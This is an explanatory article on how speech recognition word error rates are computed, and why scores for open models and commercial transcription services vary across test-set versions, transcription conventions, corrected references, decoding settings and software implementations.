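# Reproducing and comparing speech recognition benchmark scores across open-source toolkits and commercial transcription services

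## What a speech recognition score is and what reproducing it means

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. People use it for captions, meeting notes, dictation, and voice assistants. Some systems are open, meaning their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. Others are paid services that run on the provider's machines. Developers of both kinds support their accuracy claims with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of recordings that many people use to test different systems.

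The same speech recognition system often has different scores in different places, so a score is not a fixed property of the system. A ranking can also change when none of the models in it has changed. Anyone who wants to check a score, or use one to choose a system, needs to know how it was produced.

### The parts of a score

Computing a speech recognition score requires test recordings, a reference transcript for each recording, a speech recognition system, and a scoring program. The reference transcript is a human-made text of what the speaker said. The system's output for a recording is called the hypothesis, and the scoring program compares it with the reference. One of the most widely used English test sets is the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. It contains 2,620 short recordings and about 5.4 hours of speech, according to *SpeechColab Leaderboard*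 (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024).

The standard scoring program is sclite, a free tool from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It pairs each hypothesis with its reference by an identifier, lines up the words of the two texts (alignment) and counts the mismatches. Before scoring, most evaluators rewrite both texts into a common form, a step called text normalization, because some models output punctuation and capitals and others do not. Normalization, alignment, counting and averaging make up the scoring pipeline, which is everything that happens to the text after recognition.

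### Word error rate

The usual score is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. The scoring program looks for the smallest number of such edits that turns one text into the other. Suppose a speaker says "the meeting will start at nine on the third floor", which is ten words, and the system returns a sentence with one error of each kind:

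| Reference | the | meeting | will | start | at | nine | on | the | third | floor | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | the | meeting | will | start | at | five | on | – | third | floor | today |
| Error | | | | | | S | | D | | | I |

The rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. Each error adds 10 percentage points, although writing "five" for "nine" makes people miss the meeting and dropping "the" does no harm. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that researchers generally agree that a metric giving more weight to content words would be better, but do not agree on which metric to use.

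Because WER counts every word error equally, systems with similar scores can differ greatly in how well they preserve important details. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 workplace recordings that contain 1,482 exact values such as phone numbers and file paths. Two open models, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3, both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper's transcripts preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet's preserved 78.81%.

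WER can also exceed 100%, which confuses people who read it as the share of words that came out wrong. The denominator counts only reference words, but a system can insert any number of extra words. If the speaker says "thank you" and the system writes "thank you for watching this video", the four insertions on two reference words give a WER of 200%. On the Open Danish ASR Leaderboard (2026), a public ranking, the smallest Whisper model has a WER of 283% on spontaneous conversation.

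Two real examples show that transcripts with very different errors can have the same WER. The textbook chapter describes a 13-word telephone utterance in which the recognizer made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, getting fewer than half the spoken words right. That is 10 errors on 13 words, or 76.9%. Du and colleagues print a Whisper transcript of another 13-word utterance that also scores 76.9%, although it gets all 13 words right, because it adds ten more, most of them an invitation to visit a government website. They propose dividing by the length of the longer text instead, which would cap the rate at 100% and lower their example to 43.5%. WER is still the standard measure, largely because people want to compare new results with old ones.

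NIST's *OpenASR21 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2021) defines the WER of a dataset as its total errors divided by its total reference words, so a long recording counts for more than a short one. Evaluators do not normally score a whole test set by averaging the rates of single sentences.

### Open toolkits and commercial services

A toolkit is an open-source software library for building and running speech models. The most commonly mentioned are Kaldi, ESPnet, NeMo, SpeechBrain and Transformers. A toolkit supplies the code that reads audio, runs a model and writes text, and often includes training recipes. The model comes as a checkpoint, a file containing one saved version of its learned weights. For reproducing a score, the most useful addition to these is a published evaluation script. The Open ASR Leaderboard's script for NeMo, for example, takes the names of a model and a dataset, transcribes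 the recordings, normalizes both texts and prints the WER and the seconds of audio transcribed per second of computing. With the toolkit, checkpoint and script, anyone can in principle repeat the whole test and read every line of the code that produced the score.

In practice, a release may provide less than that or leave more choices open. 't Hart (2026), in *Rumble-2-Flash*, announces a small multilingual model with free weights and support in Transformers. Users can choose whether it writes numbers as digits or words and whether it keeps filler words such as "um", so a score for this model means little without those settings. Missing files are a worse problem. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Central Kurdish resources, examines a public tool that tests synthetic speech by running a recognizer on it. The study reports that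 the code could be downloaded but the Kurdish recognition checkpoint could not, so outsiders could not recompute the published intelligibility scores.

With a commercial API (application programming interface), the customer gets a network address, a list of options and, after each upload, a transcript. The options may include the language or a choice between spoken and written forms. When Du and colleagues tested Microsoft's service, users could turn off inverse text normalization, which converts "twelve dollars" into "$12". The provider keeps the weights, code and hardware. Du and colleagues list seven such services and twelve open models. They give the size of each open model and, in most cases, its architecture, but for the services they give only the month of the test.

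The same gap appears in the largest public comparison, the Open ASR Leaderboard, hosted by the model-sharing company Hugging Face. On 27 March 2026, 74 of its 86 systems were open. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) leaves the architecture and speed columns blank for closed systems.

### Execution variance and scoring variance

In a test, the system turns recordings into text, and the scoring pipeline turns that text into a number. *SURE-EVAL* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2026) names the differences that enter at each step. Execution variance means that the same model produces different text, for example because someone used a different software version, processor or search settings, or cut the audio at different points. Scoring variance means that the same text gets different scores.

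The sentence about the meeting illustrates both. Suppose a system transcribes it perfectly but writes "9" where the reference has "nine". A scoring program that compares spellings counts one substitution in ten words, a WER of 10%, while one that first converts digits to words reports 0%. This difference is scoring variance, and a better scoring rule removes it. If the same model writes "five" on a different machine, the WER is again 10%, but no scoring rule should remove that error. A reader who sees only the two 10% scores can't tell which one comes from formatting and which from a wrong word.

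On real data, the scoring step alone can change results substantially. Du and colleagues scored their 19 systems on podcast and YouTube speech with a crude pipeline, then with successively more careful ones. The careful version lowered WER by roughly 20 to 30% in relative terms and changed the ranking of the systems.

By comparison, the top three systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard on 27 March 2026 were Cohere Labs Transcribe, with an average WER of 5.42%, Zoom Scribe v1 at 5.47% and IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B at 5.52%. Each is 0.05 points behind the one above it, which is one word in two thousand, or a relative difference of about 1%. The leaderboard applies the same normalizer to every entry, which removes the crudest differences among them, but a score from a company's own web page may have used a different one. The March figures also need care when compared with later versions of the leaderboard,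 because its test data has changed. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced one such addition in November.

Peng and colleagues conclude that "a score is not an intrinsic property of a checkpoint". They consider two results directly comparable only if the relevant execution and scoring conditions are equal or belong to a class that someone has declared compatible. Few published scores come with enough detail for a reader to apply that test, so it helps to ask how far a given score can be checked.

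### Three levels of reproduction

People use "reproducing a score" for at least three different activities. They need different materials, and they test different things.

| Level | What the checker does | Open model | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Scores saved transcripts again | Possible if someone kept the transcripts | Possible on the same condition |
| Rerunning | Runs the same system on the same recordings again | Possible with the checkpoint, code and settings | Possible only in part: nobody outside can confirm that the model is the same |
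| Independent comparison | Tests the same claim with another pipeline | Possible | Possible |

The everyday meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" don't clearly separate the two. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, swapped its own definitions of them in 2020. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when another team obtains it with the original team's materials, and "replicated" when another team obtains it with materials it developed completely independently. Rerunning by an outside team fits "reproduced" well. Independent comparison is closest to "replicated", but the fit is loose because anyone comparing two existing models has to use those models.

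Rescoring requires the fewest resources of any check, and it works the same way for open and paid systems. The Open Danish ASR Leaderboard publishes the raw transcripts of all 27 systems in its June 2026 results, four of them proprietary, together with a script that recalculates the scores under other normalization rules. Anyone can use these to see how removing Danish filler words would affect the ranking, without a graphics processor and without paying a provider. In the Open ASR Leaderboard's scoring code, one function writes the reference and predicted text to a file, and a separate function reads such files and counts the errors. If the file contains normalized text, with the punctuation and capitals already removed, a checker can repeat the count but cannot try a different treatment of punctuation. Rescoring can expose an error in the counting, but it cannot establish that the named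 system produced the transcripts.

That requires rerunning the system. The maintainers of both leaderboards rerun submitted entries before they publish a score, and the Danish maintainers say they do so partly to catch differences in configuration. If the model is open and the rerun gives a different result, the checker can match the software version, then the precision, then the search settings, until the difference disappears or the checker finds its cause.

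A checker can send the same recordings to a commercial service at the same address with the same options. If the transcripts differ, the provider may have replaced the model, changed a default or altered a later processing step, but the checker can't tell which from outside. Identical transcripts show only that the service behaved the same way on those recordings. A rerun of a commercial service is therefore best treated as a new measurement with its own date.

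Even an open model's score may depend on something its developers did not release. If they published the score and a checkpoint but not the transcripts or settings, the score can be harder to check than that of a paid service whose transcripts are public.

Independent comparison gives up on the exact number and asks whether the claim behind it survives. Srivastav and colleagues give the open model Qwen3-ASR 1.7B an average English WER of 5.76%, against 7.83% for Whisper large-v3-turbo. Peng and colleagues ran both models with their own pipeline and on different hardware. Qwen3-ASR had the lower WER on all four of their English test sets:

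| English test set | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Whisper large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | 1.63% | 1.95% |
| LibriSpeech other | 3.41% | 3.97% |
| GigaSpeech | 8.75% | 9.98% |
| SlideSpeech | 7.09% | 8.76% |

For someone choosing between the two models, this agreement is more useful than an exact match of one average would be, because it does not depend on one team's scoring rules. However, both comparisons include LibriSpeech and GigaSpeech, so if one of the models was trained on those recordings, it would have had the same advantage in both.

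## Test recordings and reference transcripts

Two teams can both report a WER on GigaSpeech, a collection of audiobook, podcast and YouTube speech, without testing the same recordings. *ESB* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2022) combined eight English datasets into one benchmark, and the Open ASR Leaderboard uses ESB's prepared files for its short-form test. ESB's GigaSpeech test set has 25,619 clips, while the one Du and colleagues used has 19,930. For TED-LIUM, which consists of TED talks, ESB has 1,469 clips and Du and colleagues have 1,155. The counts match only for LibriSpeech, which its developers distribute already divided into clips.

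### Releases, subsets and clips

The two versions of the GigaSpeech test set differ by 5,689 clips and about 4.6 hours. The missing clips average only three seconds, so Du and colleagues' removal of utterances longer than 60 seconds doesn't explain the difference. A more likely cause is how teams handle clips without speech. GigaSpeech's transcripts contain labels for music, noise and silence. Gandhi and colleagues delete the labels, but a team that deletes the whole clip gets a smaller test set. The larger TED-LIUM count may include segments that the dataset's labels exclude from scoring. Gandhi and colleagues filter out these segments before evaluating a system.

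A dataset's name can also cover several releases. Volunteers keep adding recordings to Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud. Gandhi and colleagues used version 9.0, with 16,335 English test clips, and Du and colleagues used version 11.0, with 16,351. Despite the similar totals, the two test sets may not contain the same clips.

Some datasets have more than one test set. VoxPopuli, which contains speeches from the European Parliament, has a standard English test set and a separate one for accented English. Of the 19 systems that Du and colleagues tested, NVIDIA's largest NeMo model had the lowest WER on the standard set, 5.97%. On the accented set, its WER was 20.80% and it tied for 14th place, while Microsoft's service rose from fifth to first. AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, has recordings from different microphones. Gandhi and colleagues use the recordings from each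 speaker's headset, but other evaluators use those from a single distant microphone, which picks up the same words with more room noise.

Published tests use at least four versions of Earnings22, a collection of company earnings calls. Srivastav and colleagues use all 119 hours for their long-form ranking and about 5 hours for their short-form one. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a random 10 hours. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, uses six recordings of 14 to 22 minutes each (*Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*). The 5-hour version also comes from only six audio files. Gandhi and colleagues divided the data by file so that no speaker would appear in both the training and test parts, but a score from six calls depends heavily on who is speaking in them.

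Long recordings also have to be cut into clips. For Earnings22, Gandhi and colleagues used a speech recognition model to find when each word was spoken, cut the audio at punctuation marks, and split any piece longer than 20 seconds at its longest silence. They then trained another model on the resulting clips and repeated the process to get more reliable cuts. If a cut falls in the wrong place, the clip and its reference no longer contain the same words, and the mismatch counts as errors for every system.

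Good cuts, on the other hand, make the task easier. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) sent commercial services recordings from Switchboard, a set of US telephone conversations, in two forms. They sent each speaker's side of a five-minute call as one file, then sent 1,834 short files cut where the reference transcript marks speech. With the short files, Google's WER fell from 6.42% to 5.09% and Amazon's from 5.01% to 4.29%, while an older IBM Watson model's hardly changed, from 9.67% to 9.66%. The official Switchboard evaluation let research systems use the reference cuts, so comparing a published research score with a service's score on whole calls favors the research system. Models within one ranking can also receive differently cut audio. Artificial Analysis sends whole Earnings22 recordings by default, but cuts them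 into pieces of about nine minutes, or 30 seconds if necessary, for models that cannot handle the full length.

Common Voice recordings have 48,000 samples per second, Switchboard's have 8,000, and most of the other sets have 16,000, the rate at which Gandhi and colleagues trained their systems. Converting from 48,000 to 16,000 removes all sound above 8 kHz, and raising the sampling rate of telephone audio does not restore what the telephone line removed. Lossy compression, such as MP3, discards further detail. A fair comparison therefore uses identical files for open and commercial systems, although a commercial service may convert them again after upload.

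Licenses can prevent a team from sharing the files it tested. Switchboard costs money, so Gandhi and colleagues made it optional and left it out of their overall score. TED-LIUM's license forbids commercial use and distributing modified versions, and SPGISpeech, another set of financial calls, has its own user agreement. If a team cannot publish its clips, others have to rebuild them from the original data with the team's script. Gandhi and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring participants to use the benchmark's own copies. They set this rule because some of the copies are prepared and split into training and test data differently from other public versions.

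### Transcription conventions

Even if two teams use identical audio, they may score it against different texts, because transcribers follow different rules about what to write down. A verbatim transcript includes disfluencies, which are fillers such as "um", repeated words and self-corrections. A cleaned transcript omits them to make the text easier to read. Datasets also differ in whether they keep punctuation and capitals. Srivastav and colleagues describe five common English sets as follows:

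| Test set | Speech | Test duration | Reference transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean and other | Audiobooks, read aloud | 5.4 h and 5.1 h | No punctuation, capitals or disfluencies |
| AMI | Meetings, spontaneous | 9 h | Punctuation, capitals and disfluencies |
| Earnings22 | Earnings calls, partly spontaneous | 119 h (5 h in the short-form test) | Punctuation, capitals and disfluencies |
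| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 5 h | Punctuation |
| TED-LIUM v3 | Prepared talks | 3 h | Disfluencies |

Transcription conventions can differ even within one supplier's data. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes two sets of American conversation from the data company Appen. The transcripts in both sets include disfluencies and punctuation, but only one set keeps capital letters.

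Case and punctuation are easy to remove before scoring. Disfluencies are harder, and they can decide which system wins. McNamara and colleagues, who work at the transcription company Rev, had two human transcripts of the same 10 hours of Earnings22, one verbatim and one lightly edited. They scored each system against both, and then against a combined reference that accepts either version wherever the two disagree:

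| System | WER, verbatim reference | WER, cleaned reference | WER, either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 13.11% | 6.41% | 4.50% |
| Rev AI, verbatim mode | 7.74% | 14.57% | 6.35% |
| Rev AI, cleaned mode | 14.06% | 5.37% | 5.29% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 14.70% | 12.22% | 9.62% |

Rev's verbatim mode has little more than half of OpenAI's WER when scored against the verbatim reference, but it has more than twice OpenAI's WER and ranks last of the four when scored against the cleaned one. A buyer who saw only one of these columns could mistake a difference in style for a difference in accuracy. Deleting disfluencies by rule before scoring helps only a little. On a set of podcasts, removing fillers, repetitions and phrases such as "you know" lowered OpenAI's WER on the verbatim reference from 11.21% to 9.23%, but accepting either transcript lowered it to 5.45%.

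The combined reference has flaws too. McNamara and colleagues align the two transcripts and let the scoring program use either version wherever they disagree. The program searches for the combination with the fewest errors, but some combinations mix the two styles in a way that neither transcriber wrote. The number of reference words also depends on the combination, so the systems' WERs do not all have the same denominator. One model, NVIDIA's Canary, got a higher WER against the combined reference than against either transcript, which should be impossible. McNamara and colleagues traced this to a long invented passage in one file and to an alignment program that does not always find the best match. They also acknowledge that Rev's own systems probably have a small advantage because Rev produced both transcripts.

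It can be hard to tell a transcription convention from a mistake. *GigaSpeech* (2021) treats omitted fillers, omitted conjunctions and tidied repetitions as the three common transcriber errors, although someone producing cleaned-up transcripts would omit many of the same words on purpose. The dataset's developers restored such words automatically, but only in the 10,000-hour training set.

Mixing two conventions within a test set is worse than using either one throughout, because no system can predict which applies to a given clip. In a benchmark for Faetar, a minority language of southern Italy, transcribers sometimes wrote the sounds they heard and sometimes the standard form of the word. Peckham, Ong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark* that this may create an "irreducible error rate", since the audio does not contain the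 information needed to choose between the two.

### Errors in the references

Some differences between a recording and its reference are plain mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) gives an example from VoxPopuli in which the speaker begins with "Thank you Mr President" but the reference begins with "Mr President". A system that writes exactly what the speaker said makes two insertions against the 16-word reference and gets a WER of 12.5%.

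The same arithmetic applies to a whole test set. Let *t* be the words that the speakers said, *r* the reference with its *N* words, and *d*(*t*, *r*) the number of errors counted when *t* is scored against *r*. A system that transcribes everything perfectly outputs *t*, so its score is

WER = *d*(*t*, *r*) / *N*

If 30 words in a 1,000-word reference are wrong, a perfect transcript has a WER of 3%. A system can score lower only by reproducing some of the reference's errors, for example because it learned the transcribers' habits from training data. Near this level, a lower WER is therefore no longer good evidence of better transcription.

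Errors in reference transcripts are common enough to matter. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) compares two sets of human transcripts for part of Switchboard, one of them carefully corrected by hand, and finds a word difference of 5%. *Exploring Methods for the Automatic Detection of Errors in Manual Transcription* (2019) reports errors in 1,810 of 11,903 Mandarin test sentences, about 15%, even though skilled transcribers had edited them. These errors worsened the tested system's score only slightly. The share of faulty sentences is a poor guide to the effect on WER because a single wrong word makes a sentence faulty.

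Faria and colleagues measured the effect by correcting the Switchboard references. A professional linguist listened to the calls and could consult four independent human transcripts, but did not see any recognizer's output. Most of the changes restored contractions, because a conversion script had expanded every contraction into two words, such as "I'm" into "I am". The corrected references lowered the WER of all six systems by 1.67 to 2.40 percentage points.

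The order of Amazon and Microsoft changed three times as Faria and colleagues refined the scoring. The first change did not even involve their corrections. It came from replacing the original list of equivalent spellings with one from a later official evaluation:

| References and scoring rules | Amazon | Microsoft | IBM research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts and spelling list | 8.25% | 8.62% | 4.63% |
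| Original transcripts, later official spelling list | 8.05% | 7.95% | 4.39% |
| Corrected transcripts | 5.65% | 6.08% | 2.72% |
| Corrected transcripts, more lenient rules for contractions, fillers and "uh-huh" | 5.08% | 4.54% | 2.37% |

Comparable figures for LibriSpeech are scarce. The closest case is *MLS* (2020), which describes a multilingual audiobook collection. Its developers asked people to check the development and test transcripts while listening, but to correct only "clear and obvious" errors. That instruction limits the checkers' influence on the text, but it also leaves doubtful passages unchanged.

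Listening to every clip takes a lot of time, so dataset builders also use automatic checks. *A Toolbox for Construction and Analysis of Speech Datasets* (2021) suggests dividing the number of characters in each reference by the length of its clip. A rate of 30 or more characters per second may mean that the transcript contains words that are not in the audio, a typical result of cutting the recording in the wrong place.

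### Correcting a test set and keeping old scores comparable

In February 2026 Artificial Analysis released corrected reference transcripts of its VoxPopuli and Earnings22 test recordings for version 2.0 of its accuracy index, AA-WER. Its staff reviewed the transcripts by hand and changed them to match what the speakers said, fixing misheard words, restoring missing repetitions and keeping speakers' grammatical mistakes. They removed fragments of unfinished words because these have no single correct spelling, and left punctuation, capitals and fillers alone because the scoring program already handles those.

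The corrections lowered WER by an average of 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22. The VoxPopuli drop is about what one would expect if, as *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) estimates, 40% of its test clips and roughly 3% of its reference words contain an error. By comparison, only 0.63 points separated first from tenth place on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026.

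The corrected references did not help all systems equally. On VoxPopuli, WER fell by 5.4 points for Rev AI and 5.1 for Whisper large-v3 but rose by 1.4 for Google's Chirp 2. Rev AI thus gained 6.8 points on Chirp 2, although neither system's output changed. Such a shift reverses the ranking of two systems if it favors the lower-ranked one and is larger than the gap between them. Artificial Analysis does not explain why Chirp 2 scored worse, but Chirp 2 may leave out repetitions that the references now include. On Earnings22, every model scored better, and Alibaba's Qwen3 ASR Flash gained the most, at 7.7 points.

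ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led the new index at 2.3%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9%. Readers cannot isolate the effect of the corrections from the overall scores, because Artificial Analysis also added a private dataset with half the total weight, changed its text normalization and dropped AMI's distant-microphone recordings. It found so many errors in the AMI transcripts that correcting them would have required many judgment calls. The Open ASR Leaderboard still counted AMI's headset recordings in March 2026.

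A corrected test set measures transcription better, but its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If a new model has a WER of 4% on corrected references and an old model had 7% on the originals, the whole difference may come from the references. Keeping the original references allows comparison with past scores but continues to count some correct transcriptions as errors. The best solution is to rescore saved transcripts against the corrected references. Faria and colleagues archived the transcripts from all the services they tested. IBM's researchers also sent them the output of their record-setting system, so its published WER of 4.3% could be restated as 2.3%.

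Where nobody has kept the output, naming the test data precisely at least prevents false comparisons. "Earnings22" is not specific enough, and even "AA-WER v2" is ambiguous, because by May 2026 the index had reached version 2.2 through further changes to text normalization while the corrected transcripts were still at version 1.0. A usable description gives the dataset release, the test split, the transcript version and a list of the clips. Clip names alone may not be enough to identify the clips. *Many uses, many annotations for large speech corpora* describes three sets of Switchboard transcripts that divide the calls differently and give the pieces unrelated identifiers, so a passage can be located reliably only by its time in the original audio file.

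## Decoding settings and the splitting of long audio

Two teams that test the same checkpoint on the same clips can get different transcripts if their decoding settings differ. At each step, a model such as OpenAI's Whisper assigns a probability to each of about 52,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The decoding settings are the rules that a separate program follows to choose which token to write. With long recordings, the program must also choose where to cut the audio, because Whisper can process only 30 seconds at a time.

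Whisper is the most useful example because its developers measured the effect of many settings. Others have also rewritten the code that runs it, so the same checkpoints now run in several programs with different defaults.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and temperature

Greedy decoding writes the most probable token at each step without revising earlier ones. Beam search, as *Beyond WER* (2025) explains, keeps several partial transcripts, extends each one and retains those with the highest total probability. The beam size is the number of transcripts it keeps. Suppose that, in the earlier sentence about a meeting "at nine on the third floor", the model gives "five" a probability of 0.5 after "at" and "nine" 0.4. It then gives "on" a probability of 0.6 after "five" and 0.9 after "nine". Greedy decoding writes "five" because 0.5 is higher than 0.4. A beam search of size two keeps both options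 and writes "nine" because 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 is higher than 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

Beam search usually lowers WER, but not always. The paper that introduced Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), reports results on 14 English sets of short clips with greedy decoding and with beam search plus a retry rule. With the second method, the large-v2 checkpoint's WER fell on 12 of the sets, for example from 3.9% to 2.6% on read newspaper text, but it rose from 36.4% to 39.9% on AMI's distant-microphone recordings. A better search finds text to which the model assigns a higher probability, but on difficult audio that text can be less accurate. The change also reversed the order of two checkpoints on the AMI recordings. Large-v2 had a slightly lower WER than the older large checkpoint with greedy decoding (36.4% against 36.9%), but a clearly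 higher one with beam search (39.9% against 37.1%).

No single beam size is best for all audio. Phonexia, a speech technology company, tested large-v2 with beam sizes from 1 to 5. The lowest WER was 7.66% on one test set, with a size of 3, and 24.31% on another, with a size of 4. The default of 5 had a higher WER on both and was the slowest. For recordings of people with dysarthria, a speech disorder, *A Self-Training Approach for Whisper to Enhance Long Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports the best results with a size of 10, while *Goodness-of-pronunciation without phoneme time alignment* (2026) reports improvements up to a size of 100.

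Some systems also use an external language model, which learns from text alone which word sequences are likely. It can correct errors that make no sense, but it may also replace a rare name with a common word. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) reports a WER of 14.1% for an early neural recognizer on Google voice searches with a beam size of 32. Reranking the 32 candidates with a language model lowered the WER to 10.3%. Choosing the most accurate candidate every time would have lowered it to 4.3%, so the list often contained a much better transcript than the one selected.

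Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens. If *z*ᵢ is the model's raw score for token *i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most probable token, while at 1 it samples tokens according to the model's probabilities. Whisper's developers start at 0 and retry at higher temperatures, in steps of 0.2, if the average log probability is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. They also retry if gzip shrinks the text by a factor of more than 2.4, because repetitive text compresses well. This schedule, called temperature fallback, can break a loop in which the model keeps repeating the same phrase.

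Because the retries involve random draws, two runs with the same settings may not give the same text. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) used greedy decoding for this reason. As a check, it also tested a beam size of 5 on 100 clips, and WER changed by less than 1.5 points. That was too little to affect its ranking, but a 1.5-point difference would be large among leading English systems.

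### Language, prompts and carried-over text

Whisper detects the language of a recording unless the user specifies it. According to the Pashto benchmark, automatic detection misidentifies nearly all Pashto speech, so almost every word of the output is wrong. Specifying the language avoids this but gives the system information that a real user may not have. Whisper also has an option to translate speech into English, and turning it on would make the WER useless for any other language.

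Users can also supply a prompt, such as a list of names, to make certain spellings more likely. This is reasonable in daily use, but in a test the prompt could reveal words from the reference transcripts. On long recordings, the program can use the text of the previous 30 seconds as a prompt for the next 30. The model then has more context and tends to keep names and style consistent, but a badly transcribed passage can cause errors in the ones that follow. Radford and colleagues therefore carry text over only if the program produced it at a temperature below 0.5.

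### Cutting long recordings

Two methods are common for transcribing recordings longer than Whisper's 30-second window. Sequential processing transcribes one window, uses the model's predicted timestamps to find where the last complete passage ended, and starts the next window there. If a timestamp is wrong, the program can skip or repeat words. Chunked processing cuts the file into overlapping pieces, transcribes each independently and joins the texts where they overlap. It can process many pieces at once, but the model can't use the text of earlier pieces as context.

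According to the model card for OpenAI's *whisper large v3 turbo*, sequential processing lowers WER by up to 0.5 points compared with chunking. The card recommends chunking when speed matters most or when there is only one long file to transcribe.

For sequential processing, Radford and colleagues added settings one at a time and measured WER on seven sets of long recordings. These are their results for TED talks, talk-show segments and sociolinguistic interviews, with the average for all seven sets:

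| Settings | TED-LIUM | Meanwhile (talk show) | CORAAL (interviews) | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding only | 3.95% | 5.16% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| + beam search | 4.16% | 5.71% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| + temperature fallback | 4.16% | 5.71% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| + voice activity detection | 3.56% | 4.61% | 19.4% | 10.2% |
| + text of the previous window | 3.42% | 6.16% | 18.1% | 10.0% |
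| + limit on the first timestamp | 3.51% | 5.26% | 19.1% | 10.0% |

The average error rate fell by a full point without any change to the model, though most of the settings made at least one test set worse. Carrying text over between windows lowered the error rate on the interviews by 1.3 points but raised it on the talk-show segments by more than 1.5. The last setting makes the model place its first words within the first second of a window, because the model sometimes skipped the opening words. Each row includes all the settings above it, so the table doesn't show the effect of any setting alone.

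Voice activity detection finds the parts of a recording that contain speech so the program can skip the rest. Radford and colleagues did this with Whisper's own estimate that a window contains no speech, combined with its average log probability. Other programs run a separate detector first. *WhisperX* (2023) describes a program that cuts the audio according to detected speech and transcribes the pieces in batches, which made transcription almost twelve times faster with no loss of accuracy. Without the detector, batching made the transcripts worse because of errors at the cuts.

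The benefit depends on how much silence and noise the files contain. In the *Jasmin Dutch results* of the Dutch Open Speech Recognition Benchmark, a community project, detection lowered the WER of Whisper large-v2 on elderly people's read speech from 22.2% to 14.9%. On the short clips of the project's *Common Voice* test, detection changed the WER of two checkpoints by at most 0.1 points.

A detector can also discard real speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of nine dictation setups, shows both risks. OpenAI's Whisper-1 service, which transcribes the whole recording after the user stops, had the lowest WER on whispered English, 7.7%, but it produced text for every clip without speech. Another setup, which has a speech gate, had a WER of 61.1% on whispers, almost entirely from missing words, even with its voice activity detection turned off. Turning off voice activity detection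 therefore may not recover the lost words.

### The same checkpoint in different programs

A user who changes none of these settings gets the program's defaults, which differ between implementations. According to its documentation, *faster whisper*, a rewrite built for speed, uses a default beam size of 5, while the transcription function in OpenAI's code defaults to 1. The Pashto benchmark describes Whisper's default as beam search with temperature fallback. A paper that reports using "default settings" therefore needs to specify which program's defaults it used.

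Transformers, Hugging Face's toolkit, has changed how it handles long files. According to Hugging Face's documentation, an early version handled only clips of up to 30 seconds. Later versions used chunked processing, and the current default is sequential. Users can turn on temperature fallback and carried-over text with extra options, but copying values from the Whisper paper may not work. For Transformers, OpenAI's model card suggests a compression limit of 1.35 instead of the paper's 2.4, because Transformers measures the compression of tokens rather than written text.

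The Dutch benchmark ran two Whisper checkpoints in several programs on about 2.2 hours each of broadcast news and telephone conversation, with these WERs:

| Program | News, large-v2 | News, large-v3 | Telephone, large-v2 | Telephone, large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code | 11.1% | 12.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Transformers | 17.1% | 16.6% | 39.5% | 34.2% |
| faster-whisper | 10.3% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 26.0% |
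| faster-whisper, batched | 10.3% | 12.4% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| WhisperX | 12.3% | 13.0% | 31.5% | 29.8% |

For large-v2 on telephone speech, the choice of program changed WER by 14.6 points. Which checkpoint scored better also depended on the program: large-v2 beat large-v3 on both kinds of speech in OpenAI's code and faster-whisper, but lost on both in Transformers. Numerical precision, the other factor in the test, never changed a score by more than 0.3 points.

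Some of the difference comes from timestamps, because the benchmark's scoring tool can count a correct word as an error if its timestamp is wrong. The project's *Analysis of WER difference between whisper-timestamped (Whisper) and faster-whisper* attributes the gap between those two programs mainly to timestamps. It found only small differences in the text, such as whether the program splits hyphenated words. Timestamps may also explain part of the high Transformers scores, but the project did not test this. They are a less convincing explanation for WhisperX, whose developers report more precise word times than Whisper's own. Results for WhisperX also vary between studies. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) compared it with Whisper in seven languages, without adjusting either, and found WhisperX slightly more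 accurate.

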